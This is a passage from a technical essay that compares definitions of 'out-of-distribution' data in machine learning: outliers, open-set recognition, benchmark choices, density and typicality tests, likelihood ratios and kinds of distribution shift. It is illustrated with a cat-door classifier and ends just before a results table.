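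These comparisons can lead to different labels for the same animal. Suppose 40 of the 50 animals at the smart cat door one night are foxes. A fox doesn't deviate from the majority of that night's sample, so it is hardly an outlier in Grubbs's sense. But it still belongs to an unknown class, and the night's pictures come from a different distribution than the training photographs.

Researchers in these fields knew of each other's work, but not well. Scheirer and colleagues discuss earlier work on novelty detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) reports that outlier detection had received little attention in OOD research, and argues that OOD inputs fit Hawkins's old definition of an outlier.

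### Different purposes

What people call a strange input also depends on what they want to do with it. For example, a person cleaning the training set wants to find a photograph of a fox and probably delete it. A farmer with a camera on the henhouse wants the same photograph to trigger an alarm. The cat door only has to avoid classifying it as a cat or a dog. A developer who plans to add a "fox" label wants to keep it and collect more like it.

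Grubbs was interested in cleaning data, where the cause of a value matters more than how odd it is. He wants experimenters to keep a value that is merely an extreme result of ordinary variation, but to discard one if they know the procedure went badly wrong, even when the value agrees with all the others.

The other purposes call for different training data. *Analyzing rare event, anomaly, novelty and outlier detection terms*, by Carreño, Inza and Lozano, collects examples from the literature. In one study of credit-card fraud, the training data include labelled fraudulent transactions, so fraud is a rare but known class. A system that looks for foreign objects in packaged food learns only from X-ray images of normal packages. Another system stores unfamiliar inputs in a buffer. When the buffer is full, the system searches it for new classes and then updates the classifier.

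Even "rejecting an input" can serve two purposes, handling ambiguous inputs and handling inputs from unknown classes. Some classifiers with a reject option decline to answer when the evidence for a label is close to even, and Scheirer and colleagues point out that this option was not meant for inputs from other classes. The option suits the cat beside a dog (5) better than the fox (3), which the classifier may confidently label a dog. *Learning and the Unknown* (2019) makes the general point that a classifier can be uncertain about a known input and confident about an unknown one.

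Purpose doesn't explain all of the variation, though. Carreño and colleagues compare a study that predicts landslides with one that predicts failures of train doors. Both learn from past records of normal and abnormal cases and predict what will happen within a fixed period, but the landslide study calls the abnormal cases "rare events" and the train-door study calls them "anomalies". They also found two studies that use "novelty" for different problems. One learns to detect epileptic seizures from recorded seizures, while the other, the food-package study, has no abnormal examples to learn from. Carreño and colleagues attribute the inconsistent usage mainly to the separation between research areas, but note that the words have also changed over time within single disciplines.

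### Benchmarks that act as definitions

To score a detector, Hendrycks and Gimpel needed images already labeled as in-distribution or OOD, so they labeled images by the dataset they came from. For example, CIFAR-10's official test images counted as in-distribution, while random noise and images from SUN, a dataset of scenes, counted as OOD. Their main score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random in-distribution image above a random OOD image. It measures how well the detector separates the two collections, regardless of how they differ.

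Hendrycks and Gimpel tested much more than new kinds of object. The table lists some of their tests. The last column is an interpretation, since they do not sort their tests by kind of change.

| Training data | Counted as OOD | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Scenes from SUN | Classes and source |
| Messages from 15 newsgroups | Messages from 5 newsgroups left out of training | Classes only |
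| Amateur film reviews | Product reviews | Subject, though the labels are still "positive" and "negative" |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | Style of writing |
| Clear speech | Speech with street or restaurant noise | Background sound |

Noise raised the error rate of one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech networks only slightly, from 29.69% to 30.43%. They still counted the noisy recordings as OOD, and argued that it may be important to detect such inputs even if they do not greatly confuse the network. So Hendrycks and Gimpel, who popularised the term, did not require an OOD input to belong to a new class or to cause failures.

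They also asked later researchers to test on several kinds of data, including text, because results on images might not hold for other data. According to Ahmed and Courville, the usual benchmark by 2020 was to train on CIFAR-10, a collection of object images, and test against noise, scenes from LSUN, house numbers from SVHN, or objects from Tiny-ImageNet.

Hendrycks and Gimpel did not originally choose SVHN, but it shows how a benchmark can settle what a word means. A house number is OOD in this test because the network learned from CIFAR-10. For a digit classifier trained on SVHN, the CIFAR-10 images could be the OOD set. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs not only in class but also in colour, layout and how the images were collected. If one paper defined OOD inputs as those from new classes and another as those of low density, both could still run this test and report the same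 number, and in practice "OOD" would mean "from SVHN" in both.

Ahmed and Courville found that Tiny-ImageNet shares categories with CIFAR-10, including dogs, cats, frogs and birds. If all of Tiny-ImageNet counts as OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, a detector is marked wrong for accepting a picture of a dog, even though the classifier has a label for dogs.

Open-set researchers more often split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. Both sets of images then come from the same cameras and collectors, so a detector has fewer irrelevant clues to tell them apart. Scheirer and colleagues, however, ran experiments across two datasets, Caltech 256 and ImageNet. Ahmed and Courville complain that later open-set work "relapsed" into using very different datasets as the unknown inputs.

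#### What Ahmed and Courville proposed

Ahmed and Courville argue that a useful detector should flag changes in what an image is about and ignore changes in the camera or file compression. What an image is about depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies scenes, but a program that recognises objects should still recognise the bed.

To show how easy the usual benchmarks are, they built a deliberately simple detector. It models only the colours of individual pixels, not shapes or objects, using a mixture of three bell curves. They scored it by average precision, which is high when the inputs a detector ranks as most suspicious are anomalies. On four of five common test sets for CIFAR-10, it scored between 96.8% and 99.8%. It did badly only on one version of LSUN (58.1%), where a simple measure of how many edges an image contains reached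 about 87.5%.

Their preferred test leaves out one class at a time. For CIFAR-10, they train ten classifiers, each on nine classes, and check whether each flags images of the class left out of its training. On this test the pixel-colour model averaged 11.2%. Random guessing would score about 10%, because one image in ten is an anomaly. The 11.2% is not directly comparable with the 99% scores, because average precision depends on the share of anomalies in a test.

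Ahmed and Courville also proposed harder tests with closely related classes from ImageNet: 12 kinds of hound, 10 of car, 9 of snake, 6 of spider and 6 of fungus. For example, a program might be trained on five kinds of spider and have to detect that the sixth is new. They chose these tests with applications in mind, such as alerting biologists to a possible new species.

Classifiers did poorly on these tests. When Ahmed and Courville used the classifier's highest label score as the confidence score, average precision on CIFAR-10 was 34.9%. It ranged from 14.1% when automobiles were the class left out of training to 49.1% when deer were. Automobiles were presumably hard to detect because the classifier had still been trained on trucks, which look similar. On the spiders, average precision was 21.2%, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

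They then trained the classifiers on a second task, predicting how far an image had been rotated. This raised average precision on CIFAR-10 to 40.2% and classification accuracy from 96.0% to 96.8%. Hiding part of each training image also improved accuracy, but average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. From this, they warn that better accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better detection. The warning is reasonable, but the drop in average precision is smaller than the variation between their repeated runs.

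The low scores are good evidence that older benchmarks made detecting new objects look easier than it is. They are weaker evidence that OOD detection is well-motivated only when the change is semantic. The hospital that wants predictions only for familiar kinds of scan is a counterexample, and according to Ahmed and Courville's own argument, what matters depends on the task.

Their paper also added to the confusion over words. They renamed realistic OOD detection "anomaly detection" to separate it from the kind they criticise. They also discourage tests with one normal class and many abnormal ones, although other researchers were already using these tests under the same name.

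### Writing habits

Some of the variation may come from carelessness. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes several ways machine-learning papers misuse language, such as loosely using a term that has an exact technical meaning.

One of their examples is the term "covariate shift". The paper that introduced batch normalization, a popular technique for training neural networks, describes covariate shift as a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, but omits the condition that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The paper became so influential that Google Scholar listed it first for "covariate shift" when Lipton and Steinhardt were writing, so a newcomer who searched for the term there would have found the looser definition first.

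They also discuss "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's phrase for words that pack several meanings together. For example, "generalization" can mean doing well on test data from the same source as the training data, or in a new setting. A reader who confuses the two will overestimate a system. "Out-of-distribution" seems to be a suitcase word too, though that is an inference.

They acknowledge that their explanation of the bad habits is speculative. They suspect that the field's rapid growth since about 2012 brought in authors who did not know the older terms, and reviewers too inexperienced or too busy to object. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements to distinguish this cause from others.

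#### A count of how papers use the words

Carreño and colleagues measured how consistently researchers use some of these terms. They first gave each word one meaning, based on their reading of the literature. They used "outlier" for unlabelled data, "anomaly" for labelled data, "rare event" for labelled time series, and "novelty" for cases where the abnormal class is missing from training. They then searched for each word in Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore. From each search, they took the 50 most cited papers since 2000 and the first 50 results from after 2014, and checked whether each paper used the word their definitions would assign.

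The words matched in 725 of 1,200 cases, or about 60%. Some papers may appear in more than one sample. The rates for individual words come from adding up the six samples:

| Word in the paper | Matches, out of 300 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 234 | 78% |
| Rare event | 190 | 63% |
| Novelty | 153 | 51% |
| Anomaly | 148 | 49% |

Carreño and colleagues conclude that the literature supports their scheme. It does in that their meaning was the most common of the four for every word, but slightly more than half of the papers on "anomalies" used a different meaning. Most of those papers involved time series, which Carreño and colleagues call rare events. They both designed the scheme and sorted the papers, so another team might have got different figures.

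The numbers do not establish their other belief, that the confusion is growing. Matches were less common among the recent papers in two of the three search engines, but the older sample consisted of highly cited papers and the recent one of whatever the search returned first. The count also leaves out "out-of-distribution" and "open-set recognition", so it does not measure how consistently researchers use those terms.

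### When do different definitions cause harm?

The variety in definitions is largely justified, because different tasks need different ones. Grubbs's comparison needs a whole sample, while a cat door has to evaluate one picture at a time. A face-recognition gate has to reject strangers but not a known employee in bad light.

But while the defence justifies having several concepts, it doesn't justify giving them all the same name, or using two names for one problem, as with the landslides and the train doors. Lipton and Steinhardt accept that a broad word can be useful in ordinary speech or as the name of a field, but they object to using it in technical arguments, where a reader has to know which meaning applies.

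Different definitions are mostly harmless when a paper states its own and tests what it defines. Scheirer and colleagues define their problem by unknown classes and require some in every evaluation, so readers who prefer another definition can still see what a good result would show. Hendrycks and Gimpel's newsgroup test is similarly easy to interpret, because the two sets of messages differ mainly in subject.

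Problems arise when a paper's test doesn't match its definition. If a paper defines OOD inputs as members of new classes but counts all of Tiny-ImageNet as OOD, it penalizes a detector for correctly accepting images that belong to the training classes. If it uses SVHN instead, the labels fit the definition, but a detector could score well by responding to the colours rather than the new classes.

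The name of the task alone can mislead readers in the same way. Suppose the owner of the cat door wants to keep foxes out and buys a detector advertised as "99% at OOD detection". A seller could advertise Ahmed and Courville's pixel-colour model that way based on three of its five benchmark results, but the model did little better than guessing on unfamiliar classes from the same dataset.

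## Can "out-of-distribution" simply mean "different from the training data"?

The shortest definition of OOD data is "data that differ from the training data", and Guérin and colleagues use a version of it to describe what OOD detectors are meant to identify. *Explanation Shift* (2023) gives a more precise definition, in which a new dataset is OOD if its inputs come from a distribution P(X′) that differs from the distribution P(X) of the training inputs.

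This definition is mathematically sound, but most people who use the term would not accept its consequences. Almost every dataset a model is used on would count as out-of-distribution, and the term could not be applied to a single photograph.

### Different sources can produce the same input

*Explanation Shift* defines OOD for datasets, not individual images. A single input can fit two sources equally well, as a toy example in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) shows. Each input is one number. The target source has two classes, bell curves of equal width centred at −μ and +μ, and the OOD source is the same pair of curves shifted by a distance Δ.

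Let μ and the standard deviation be 1, and let Δ be 2. The target classes are then centred at −1 and 1, and the OOD classes at 1 and 3. An input of exactly 1 has the same density under both sources, about 0.23, so its value is no evidence of which source it came from. The source still matters, because the more probable label is the second class if the input came from the target source and the first class if it came from the OOD source.

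To call this input OOD is therefore to make a claim about its history, which nobody at the cat door knows.

The definition also sets no minimum size for a difference. If half the training photographs show dogs and 51% of the new ones do, the distributions differ, and with about 10,000 new photographs the difference would equal two standard errors. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) acknowledges that the assumption of one shared distribution rarely holds in practice, and mentions hospitals whose patients or protocols differ from those in the training data. A detector that followed the strict definition and had enough data would raise an alarm almost all the time.

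So someone has to decide which differences matter. *Explanation Shift* partly does this with two further definitions. Data have "out-of-distribution predictions" if the model's outputs on them are distributed differently from its outputs on the training data, and "out-of-distribution explanations" if the explanations of those outputs are distributed differently. For example, if every new photograph is slightly darker but the classifier ignores brightness, the inputs are OOD but the predictions are not.

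However, looking at only one feature of the data can hide a difference. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves this for detectors that reduce an input to a single score. If inputs are grouped by score and each group is split in two, moving some probability from one half of each group to the other changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores. For example, a detector that scores images only by average brightness would miss the change if a tenth of the cats at each level of brightness were replaced with equally bright dogs.

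### Is an OOD input one that the source could never produce?

A definition based on support does apply to single inputs. An input is OOD if the training density at that input is zero, meaning the source could never have produced it.

Many distributions, however, have a support that includes every possible value. A bell curve never reaches zero, so every number is in its support. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to a collection of photographs makes the density positive at every possible image. A picture of an airplane then has some tiny probability of being a noisy picture of a cat, so under the support definition, no input to the cat-or-dog classifier would be OOD.

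Le Lan and Dinh accept that an input from outside the support would arguably be an anomaly. They also grant that one can assume that CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and SVHN (house numbers) do not overlap, but they advise scepticism about this assumption, partly because intuition about high-dimensional spaces is unreliable.

In practice, researchers use a looser idea than literal support. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026), for example, describes one Gaussian distribution as lying within the "effective training support" of others. The literal support of each Gaussian is the whole plane, so "effective" must imply some cut-off, presumably around the region where training samples are reasonably common.

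Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, study what they call diversity shift, in which test data come from a region of the input space unseen in training while the process that generates the data stays the same. They cut connected holes out of 40 tables of data, trained models on what was left and tested them on the contents of the holes. These OOD inputs are surrounded by training examples, which shows that an input can be OOD without being extreme.

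But every finite dataset has gaps. Dimitriadis and colleagues illustrate how they handle them with a surface made of cosine waves. They treat test points in a gap as in-distribution if the gap is small compared with a wave, and as OOD if it is about as wide as a wave. This is sensible, because a model can fill in a small gap from the surrounding data but cannot guess a whole wave. However, the definition then needs a length scale, and it is far from obvious what that would be for data such as cat photographs.

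A definition with a stated scale can support a clear result. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a model built from smooth curves lost less accuracy inside the holes than LightGBM did (p = 0.006), although LightGBM scores well on ordinary tests of tabular data. The result applies to holes of this kind, and they say they studied only diversity shift.

### Low density in a thousand dimensions

If probability never reaches zero, we can instead call an input OOD when its density is low, which is how Ruff and colleagues define anomalies. This rule works well for a bell curve in one dimension, where values far from the mean are both rare and low in density. In many dimensions, rarity and low density don't always coincide.

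Each sample from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is a list of 1,000 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density at a sample is proportional to e^(−r²/2), where r is its distance from the centre, the list of 1,000 zeros. The density is therefore highest at the centre.

But the source practically never produces a sample near the centre. The squared distance r² is a sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is usually close to 1,000, and r is close to √1000, or 31.6. About 95% of samples lie at distances between 30.2 and 33.0. At a distance of 31.6, the density is lower than at the centre by a factor of e^500, or roughly 10^217. Samples still fall there because there is far more volume at that distance. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 31.6 has 10^1500 times the volume of a ball of radius 1, which more than makes up for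 the lower density.

A detector that flags low density would therefore rate the list of zeros as the most normal input possible. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, conclude that a lack of samples in a region is not the same as low density there.

The effect also occurs with discrete probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable single sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But more than 10^28 sequences have 60 heads, and anyone who saw 100 heads would suspect that somebody had switched the coin.

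#### Reversing the order with a change of units

Li and colleagues note that densities depend on the units of measurement. A change of units can also reverse which of two inputs has the higher density. If f is a smooth, invertible change of units, the new density at f(x) is the old density at x divided by |f′(x)|, the factor by which f stretches the axis near x, so the density rises where f pushes points together.

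Suppose a camera records the brightness x of each photograph as a number between 0 and 1, and the density is p(x) = 2x, so that bright photographs are more common. Compare a dark photograph (x = 0.2) with a bright one (x = 0.8):

| Number recorded | Density of the dark photograph | Density of the bright photograph |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| x⁴ | 12.5 | 0.78 |

All three rows describe the same photographs, and the recorded numbers contain the same information. But the dark photograph is more suspicious than the bright one if the camera stores x, the bright one is more suspicious if it stores x⁴, and all photographs are equally suspicious if it stores x².

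Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any density that is positive everywhere and practically any ranking of the inputs, some invertible change of representation makes the densities follow that ranking. In two or more dimensions, an invertible change can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A perfect model of the density does not help, because the proofs already assume one.

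They also constructed an image of 15,625 pixels to show the problem in ordinary colour values. Most pixels are some shade of black, and a few are white. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a density rule picks out a particular dark grey. The white pixels fall within a range of colours a thousand times smaller than the range of the black ones, so both groups have the same density.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that nobody chose the usual representation of images to help a detector, though they concede that people rarely choose one to defeat a detector either. Nobody stores brightness to the fourth power, but ordinary pixel values also depend on how manufacturers tuned the sensor and how software shrank the image. This may not matter much to an engineer whose detector works, but it matters a great deal for a definition, because whether a photograph is out-of-distribution should not depend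 on its file format.

### House numbers that looked more probable than photographs

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) showed that the density rule can fail on real images. The paper studied generative models, which learn the distribution of a set of images and can then estimate the density of any new image. The researchers trained one such model, Glow, on CIFAR-10 and expected it to assign lower densities to house numbers from SVHN, but it did not.

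A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density, the CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over the 3,072 numbers that make up one image, the gap is about 3,300 bits. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits, and two other types of generative model showed the same effect. Averaging five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

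Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's pixels vary less, so its images lie nearer the middle of the distribution, where the density is high. They call the approximation behind this explanation crude, but they used it to predict that turning images greyer, which moves every pixel towards the middle value, would raise their density, and it did. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

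Later work has made the result look less strange. Zhang and Wischik reproduce it without a neural network. Suppose the training data come from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the OOD data from one with the same mean and standard deviation 0.1. Under the correct density for the training data, the average log density is −1.42 for the training data and −0.92 for the OOD data. The OOD average is higher because those data all lie close to the peak. Since the density is correct, the only error is expecting OOD data to have low density.

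Researchers still disagree about how much of the CIFAR-10 result is the model's fault. Le Lan and Dinh discuss a paper written at the same time as theirs that assumes that normal and anomalous data never overlap. If so, a perfect model would give every house number a density of zero, and the high densities must be errors of estimation. If the two do overlap, even a perfect model could prefer house numbers. Le Lan and Dinh show that this can happen with a perfect model, but not that it explains this particular case. The problem may also be less common outside image data, judging by the title of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*

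### Typicality

One reply is to keep the density model and change the rule. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes that in-distribution inputs should have a typical density, neither too low nor too high. In the 1,000-dimensional example, typical inputs form a thin shell about 31.6 from the origin. The list of zeros is at the origin, far from the shell, so it counts as OOD.

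Their test takes a batch of inputs and averages the negative logarithm of their densities. It then compares this average with the average for the training data. To decide how large a gap is too large, they draw many batches from held-out data of the training source and see how much the average varies by chance. The table gives the share of batches that the test flagged, using Glow:

| Trained on | Tested on | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
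|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits) | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test wrongly flagged at most 2% of batches from the training source in these three settings. It therefore handles the case in which the density rule seemed absurd, provided that the inputs arrive in batches. The need for batches makes sense if "OOD" describes sources, since ten images provide more evidence about their source than two do. The test would be less useful for a cat door that has to evaluate one visitor at a time.

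Larger batches did not fix every failure. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, even when each batch held 150 images. When a model was trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the average for CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average for new faces was, so no threshold could have flagged the CIFAR images without also flagging the new faces.

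*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that single scores have this weakness, and the Gaussian example shows it too. A list whose first number is 31.6 and whose other 999 numbers are zero lies at the typical distance from the centre, so it passes the typicality test, even though its first number is more than 31 standard deviations from the mean. Typicality also depends on the units. Le Lan and Dinh point out that every batch passes if the units make the density the same everywhere, as x² does in the brightness example.

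### Unusual compared with what?

Zhang and Wischik think that the mistake is to look at only one distribution. They accept low density as a test for outliers. But they take OOD detection to mean deciding whether an input came from the training source or from another one, and for that it is necessary to compare two densities. They use the likelihood ratio

LR(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x),

where p_in is the density of the training source and p_out that of the rival.

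Their argument rests on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933. It says that among all tests with the same rate of false alarms, the one that flags inputs with a high likelihood ratio misses the fewest inputs from the rival source. It therefore also achieves the best possible AUROC, the usual score for OOD detectors. A Bayesian calculation leads to the same ratio. If a share α of all inputs comes from the rival source, then the probability that a given input does is

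1 / (1 + (1 − α) / (α × LR)).

In the earlier pair of bell curves, the training source has standard deviation 1 and the rival 0.1. At x = 0 the ratio is 10, so an input there has a 91% probability of coming from the rival if half of all inputs do, and a 9% probability if only one in a hundred does. An input at x = 4 is almost certainly from the training source, although it is an outlier for that source.

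If the rival instead has a standard deviation of 10, the ratio falls to 0.1 at x = 0 and rises to about 275 at x = 4. The training source and both inputs have not changed, but the suspicious input is now 4 instead of 0. So the training distribution alone does not determine whether an input looks out-of-distribution.

The ratio also stays the same when the units change, because both densities are divided by the same |f′(x)|, which cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios partly for this reason. As Christopher Bishop observed in 1994, the low-density rule is the special case in which the rival source spreads its inputs evenly over the whole space. For images, such a source would mostly produce random noise. The low-density rule gives different answers in different units because a source that spreads its inputs evenly when the camera stores x does not do so when it stores x⁴.

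#### The difficulty of choosing a rival

One objection is that nobody knows in advance which inputs will turn up. Zhang and Wischik admit that p_out is hard to obtain, and they describe substitutes that researchers have used. One is a large collection of miscellaneous images. Another consists of training images altered to remove the objects but keep the background. A third assumes a p_out that gives higher density to images that compress into small files. Images of house numbers get high densities partly because they are simple, and dividing by this p_out removes that advantage. Zhang and Wischik also reinterpret detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty as likelihood ratios with an implicit p_out, though they know of no work on what that distribution would look like.

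The optimality proof covers these substitutes only when they match the true rival. Zhang and Wischik leave open how well a ratio built for one rival works against others. But guessing the rival may be unavoidable. According to Le Lan and Dinh, the paper that assumed no overlap also concludes that no test can beat chance at separating a known source from an unspecified one. If that is right, every detector that works relies on some assumption about the rival, even if its designers never stated it.

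Comparisons of detectors are consistent with this. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested several well-known methods on 16 pairs of in-distribution and OOD datasets, and none consistently outperformed the others. In their toy examples, the best method depended on the structure of the two datasets. They suggest that OOD detection "may be too broad" a problem and that researchers should work on more specific versions of it.

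Zhang and Wischik's approach is weaker as an account of meaning. Since "semantics" is hard to define rigorously, they propose to define the semantics of the training data as whatever features the rival lacks. The semantics of pet photographs would then include being a cat or a dog if the rival is a collection of foxes, and being in focus if it is a collection of blurred cats. Ahmed and Courville, who wanted detectors to respond only to changes in what an image is about, would be unlikely to call focus semantic. The likelihood ratio is principled once a rival is chosen, but that choice depends on what the system is for.

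### Farquhar and Gal's four kinds of OOD data

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, object to the standard definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution", and propose to divide OOD data into four types:

- transformed distributions
- related distributions
- complement distributions
- synthetic distributions.

They sort existing datasets, evaluations and techniques by these types, and provide a template for stating which shifts a paper covers. They are concerned that if a method improves results on one kind of OOD data, people may believe it has made progress on OOD data in general.

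Each of the names raises a question that "different" does not. If a distribution is transformed, one can ask how it was transformed, and if it is a complement, one can ask what it is the complement of. For the cat-or-dog classifier, blurring looks like a transformation, and foxes seem to belong to the complement of cats and dogs, although this is only a natural reading of the words. "Related" is the least informative of the four names on its own, since any two collections of animal photographs are related in some way.

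Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) make a similar complaint about test sets in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They say that researchers evaluate most detectors on standard datasets that are "arbitrarily different from training data", and that there is no clear definition of a good OOD dataset. They propose dividing OOD images into two categories, based on whether they resemble the training images in appearance or in meaning.

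### What each definition has to specify

"Different from the training data" is too vague to use as it stands, but several narrower senses of "OOD" are usable if a paper supplies the missing details:

| Sense of "OOD" | What a paper has to specify | What the definition applies to |
|---|---|---|
| From a different source | Both sources, the features to compare and how large a difference counts | A dataset or batch |
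| Outside the region that the training data cover | How to represent the inputs and how wide a gap counts | One input |
| Low in density, which is better called an outlier | How to represent the inputs and the threshold | One input |
| Atypical in density | The density model and the tolerance | One input, though tests work better on batches |
| From a rival source | The rival and how common its inputs are | One input, as a probability |
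| Outside a list of labels or concepts | The list and who decides what an input shows | One input |

The last row includes the rule about labels that Yang and colleagues use. It avoids the problems with density, because whether a fox is a cat or a dog does not depend on the units. The list can also contain combinations. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) studies programs that generate images. It calls a generated image OOD if its combination of named concepts never occurs in the training set. Suppose the concepts are the animals on the left and right, and a program generates a dog on the left and a cat on the right. If the training set contains only pairs of dogs and pairs of cats, the image is "compositionally" OOD, because each animal has appeared in its position but never with the other. If every training image has the cat on the left and the dog on the right, the image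 is "positionally" OOD, because only the order is new.

A definition based on a list ignores any difference the list doesn't cover. A blurred cat is still a cat, so someone who worries about blur needs one of the other senses of "out-of-distribution". For the owner of the cat door, the most useful claim would probably name the other distribution that inputs might come from. "Detects OOD inputs" could become "separates photographs of cats and dogs from photographs of foxes taken by the same camera, when one visitor in twenty is a fox", which is a much narrower claim but one the owner could check.

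## Which failures come from changes in the data after training?

Several things could change at the smart cat door after the engineers finish training its classifier. Visitors could start coming at night, so that the photographs are darker. Dogs could become more common. The owner could adopt a small dog and want the door to open for it, or foxes could move into the neighbourhood. In terms of the joint distribution P(X,Y), each of these is a different kind of distribution shift:

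| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the cat door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which inputs turn up | The right label for a given input | Photographs are darker |
| Label shift | How common each known class is | What members of each class look like | Dogs become more common |
| Concept shift | The right label for a given input | Which inputs turn up | The door should open for one particular dog |
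| New-class shift | The list of classes that occur | What cats and dogs look like | Foxes arrive |

In *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, Piratla (2023) defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed, label shift as a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed, and concept shift as a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays fixed.

Identifying a shift requires knowing what stayed fixed as well as what changed, because most shifts change both P(X) and P(Y). In the toy collection of 1,000 photographs, where X is only the setting, 40% of the photographs were indoors, and 75% of those showed cats. Suppose people start taking 80% of their photographs indoors, but the share of cats in each setting, P(Y|X), stays the same. This is covariate shift, but the overall share of cats also rises, from 50% to 67%. Suppose instead that cats come to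 make up 90% of the animals, but cats and other animals are each indoors as often as before, so P(X|Y) stays the same. This is label shift, but P(Y|X) also changes, because 96% of the indoor photographs now show cats.

A shift can exist without any change after training, because the training data may have been unrepresentative from the start. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who collect handwriting and discard illegible characters, even though some characters are more likely than others to be written unclearly. The resulting data has too few of those characters and no illegible examples, which the finished program will encounter as soon as it is used.

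Three of the eight inputs to the cat-or-dog classifier could come from covariate shift: the blurred cat (1), the dog of an unfamiliar breed (2) and the very odd photograph of a dog (8), which the classifier still gets right. The fox (3) and the airplane (4) belong to new classes. Some papers also count attacks, such as the altered cat (6), as covariate shift. The classifier can get the ordinary dog (7) and the cat beside a dog (5) wrong without any shift. The list has no examples of label shift or concept shift because a single photograph cannot show that dogs have become more common or that the owner has changed the rules.

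### Corruption, new domains and unseen subgroups

A corruption damages an image without changing what it shows. Mohseni and colleagues count changes in weather and lighting, JPEG compression and faded colours as covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) adds equipment faults, such as a camera that starts to produce blurred images or a sensor that vibrates because its mounting has worn out.

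One of their examples of covariate shift seems to be in the wrong category. A software module reports the temperature in Celsius to a system that expects Fahrenheit. A reading of 30 used to mean frost and now means a hot day, so the right label for the same input has changed, but their formula for covariate shift requires it to stay the same. Heavy blur raises a similar problem. If a photo of a cat is so blurred that nobody could tell whether it shows a cat or a dog, "cat" is still the right label only by convention. Researchers who build corrupted test sets follow that convention and keep the label of the original image.

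A change of domain is a change in where the inputs come from. Piratla defines a domain as a collection of inputs that share hidden factors, such as a font, a speaker or the style of a website. What counts as a domain depends on the application. For a program that reads chest X-rays, a domain could be all X-rays from hospitals with the same scanner, or from patients of the same age or sex. Piratla cites a study in which speech recognition systems got about 4% of words wrong for American accents and 11% to 55% for Indian accents. In another study, an object detector's average precision on sofas varied from 0.1 to 1 depending on the camera angle.

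Subgroup shift is harder to distinguish from a change of domain, since patients of one age could be called a subgroup or a domain. The usual case is a group that is rare in the training data or missing from it, like the unfamiliar breed. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 95% of ordinary dogs but only 50% of dogs of one rare breed. If the breed makes up 2% of the dogs, accuracy on dogs is about 94%, so few people would notice a problem. If the breed becomes fashionable and makes up 40%, accuracy falls to 77%, although neither the classifier nor the look of any breed has changed.

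### Why does a model fail if the right labels stay the same?

Under pure covariate shift, a classifier that had learned the true P(Y|X) for every possible photograph would still give the best possible answer to each one. Real classifiers learn P(Y|X) from a finite sample, and only learn it well where that sample has enough data.

Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, tested this with artificial data, which let them keep P(Y|X) exactly the same. They drew 20,000 training points from a standard normal distribution in two or four dimensions and assigned classes with a fixed formula. For the test points, they moved, stretched or rotated the distribution. They then divided the space into two regions, one where the training data were at least as dense as the shifted test data and one where they were less dense, and measured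 accuracy on 10,000 points in each.

The table shows results for three of the five algorithms in four dimensions, with all three changes applied at once. The boundary between the two classes is almost flat under the simple rule, while the classes alternate in bands under the complex rule.

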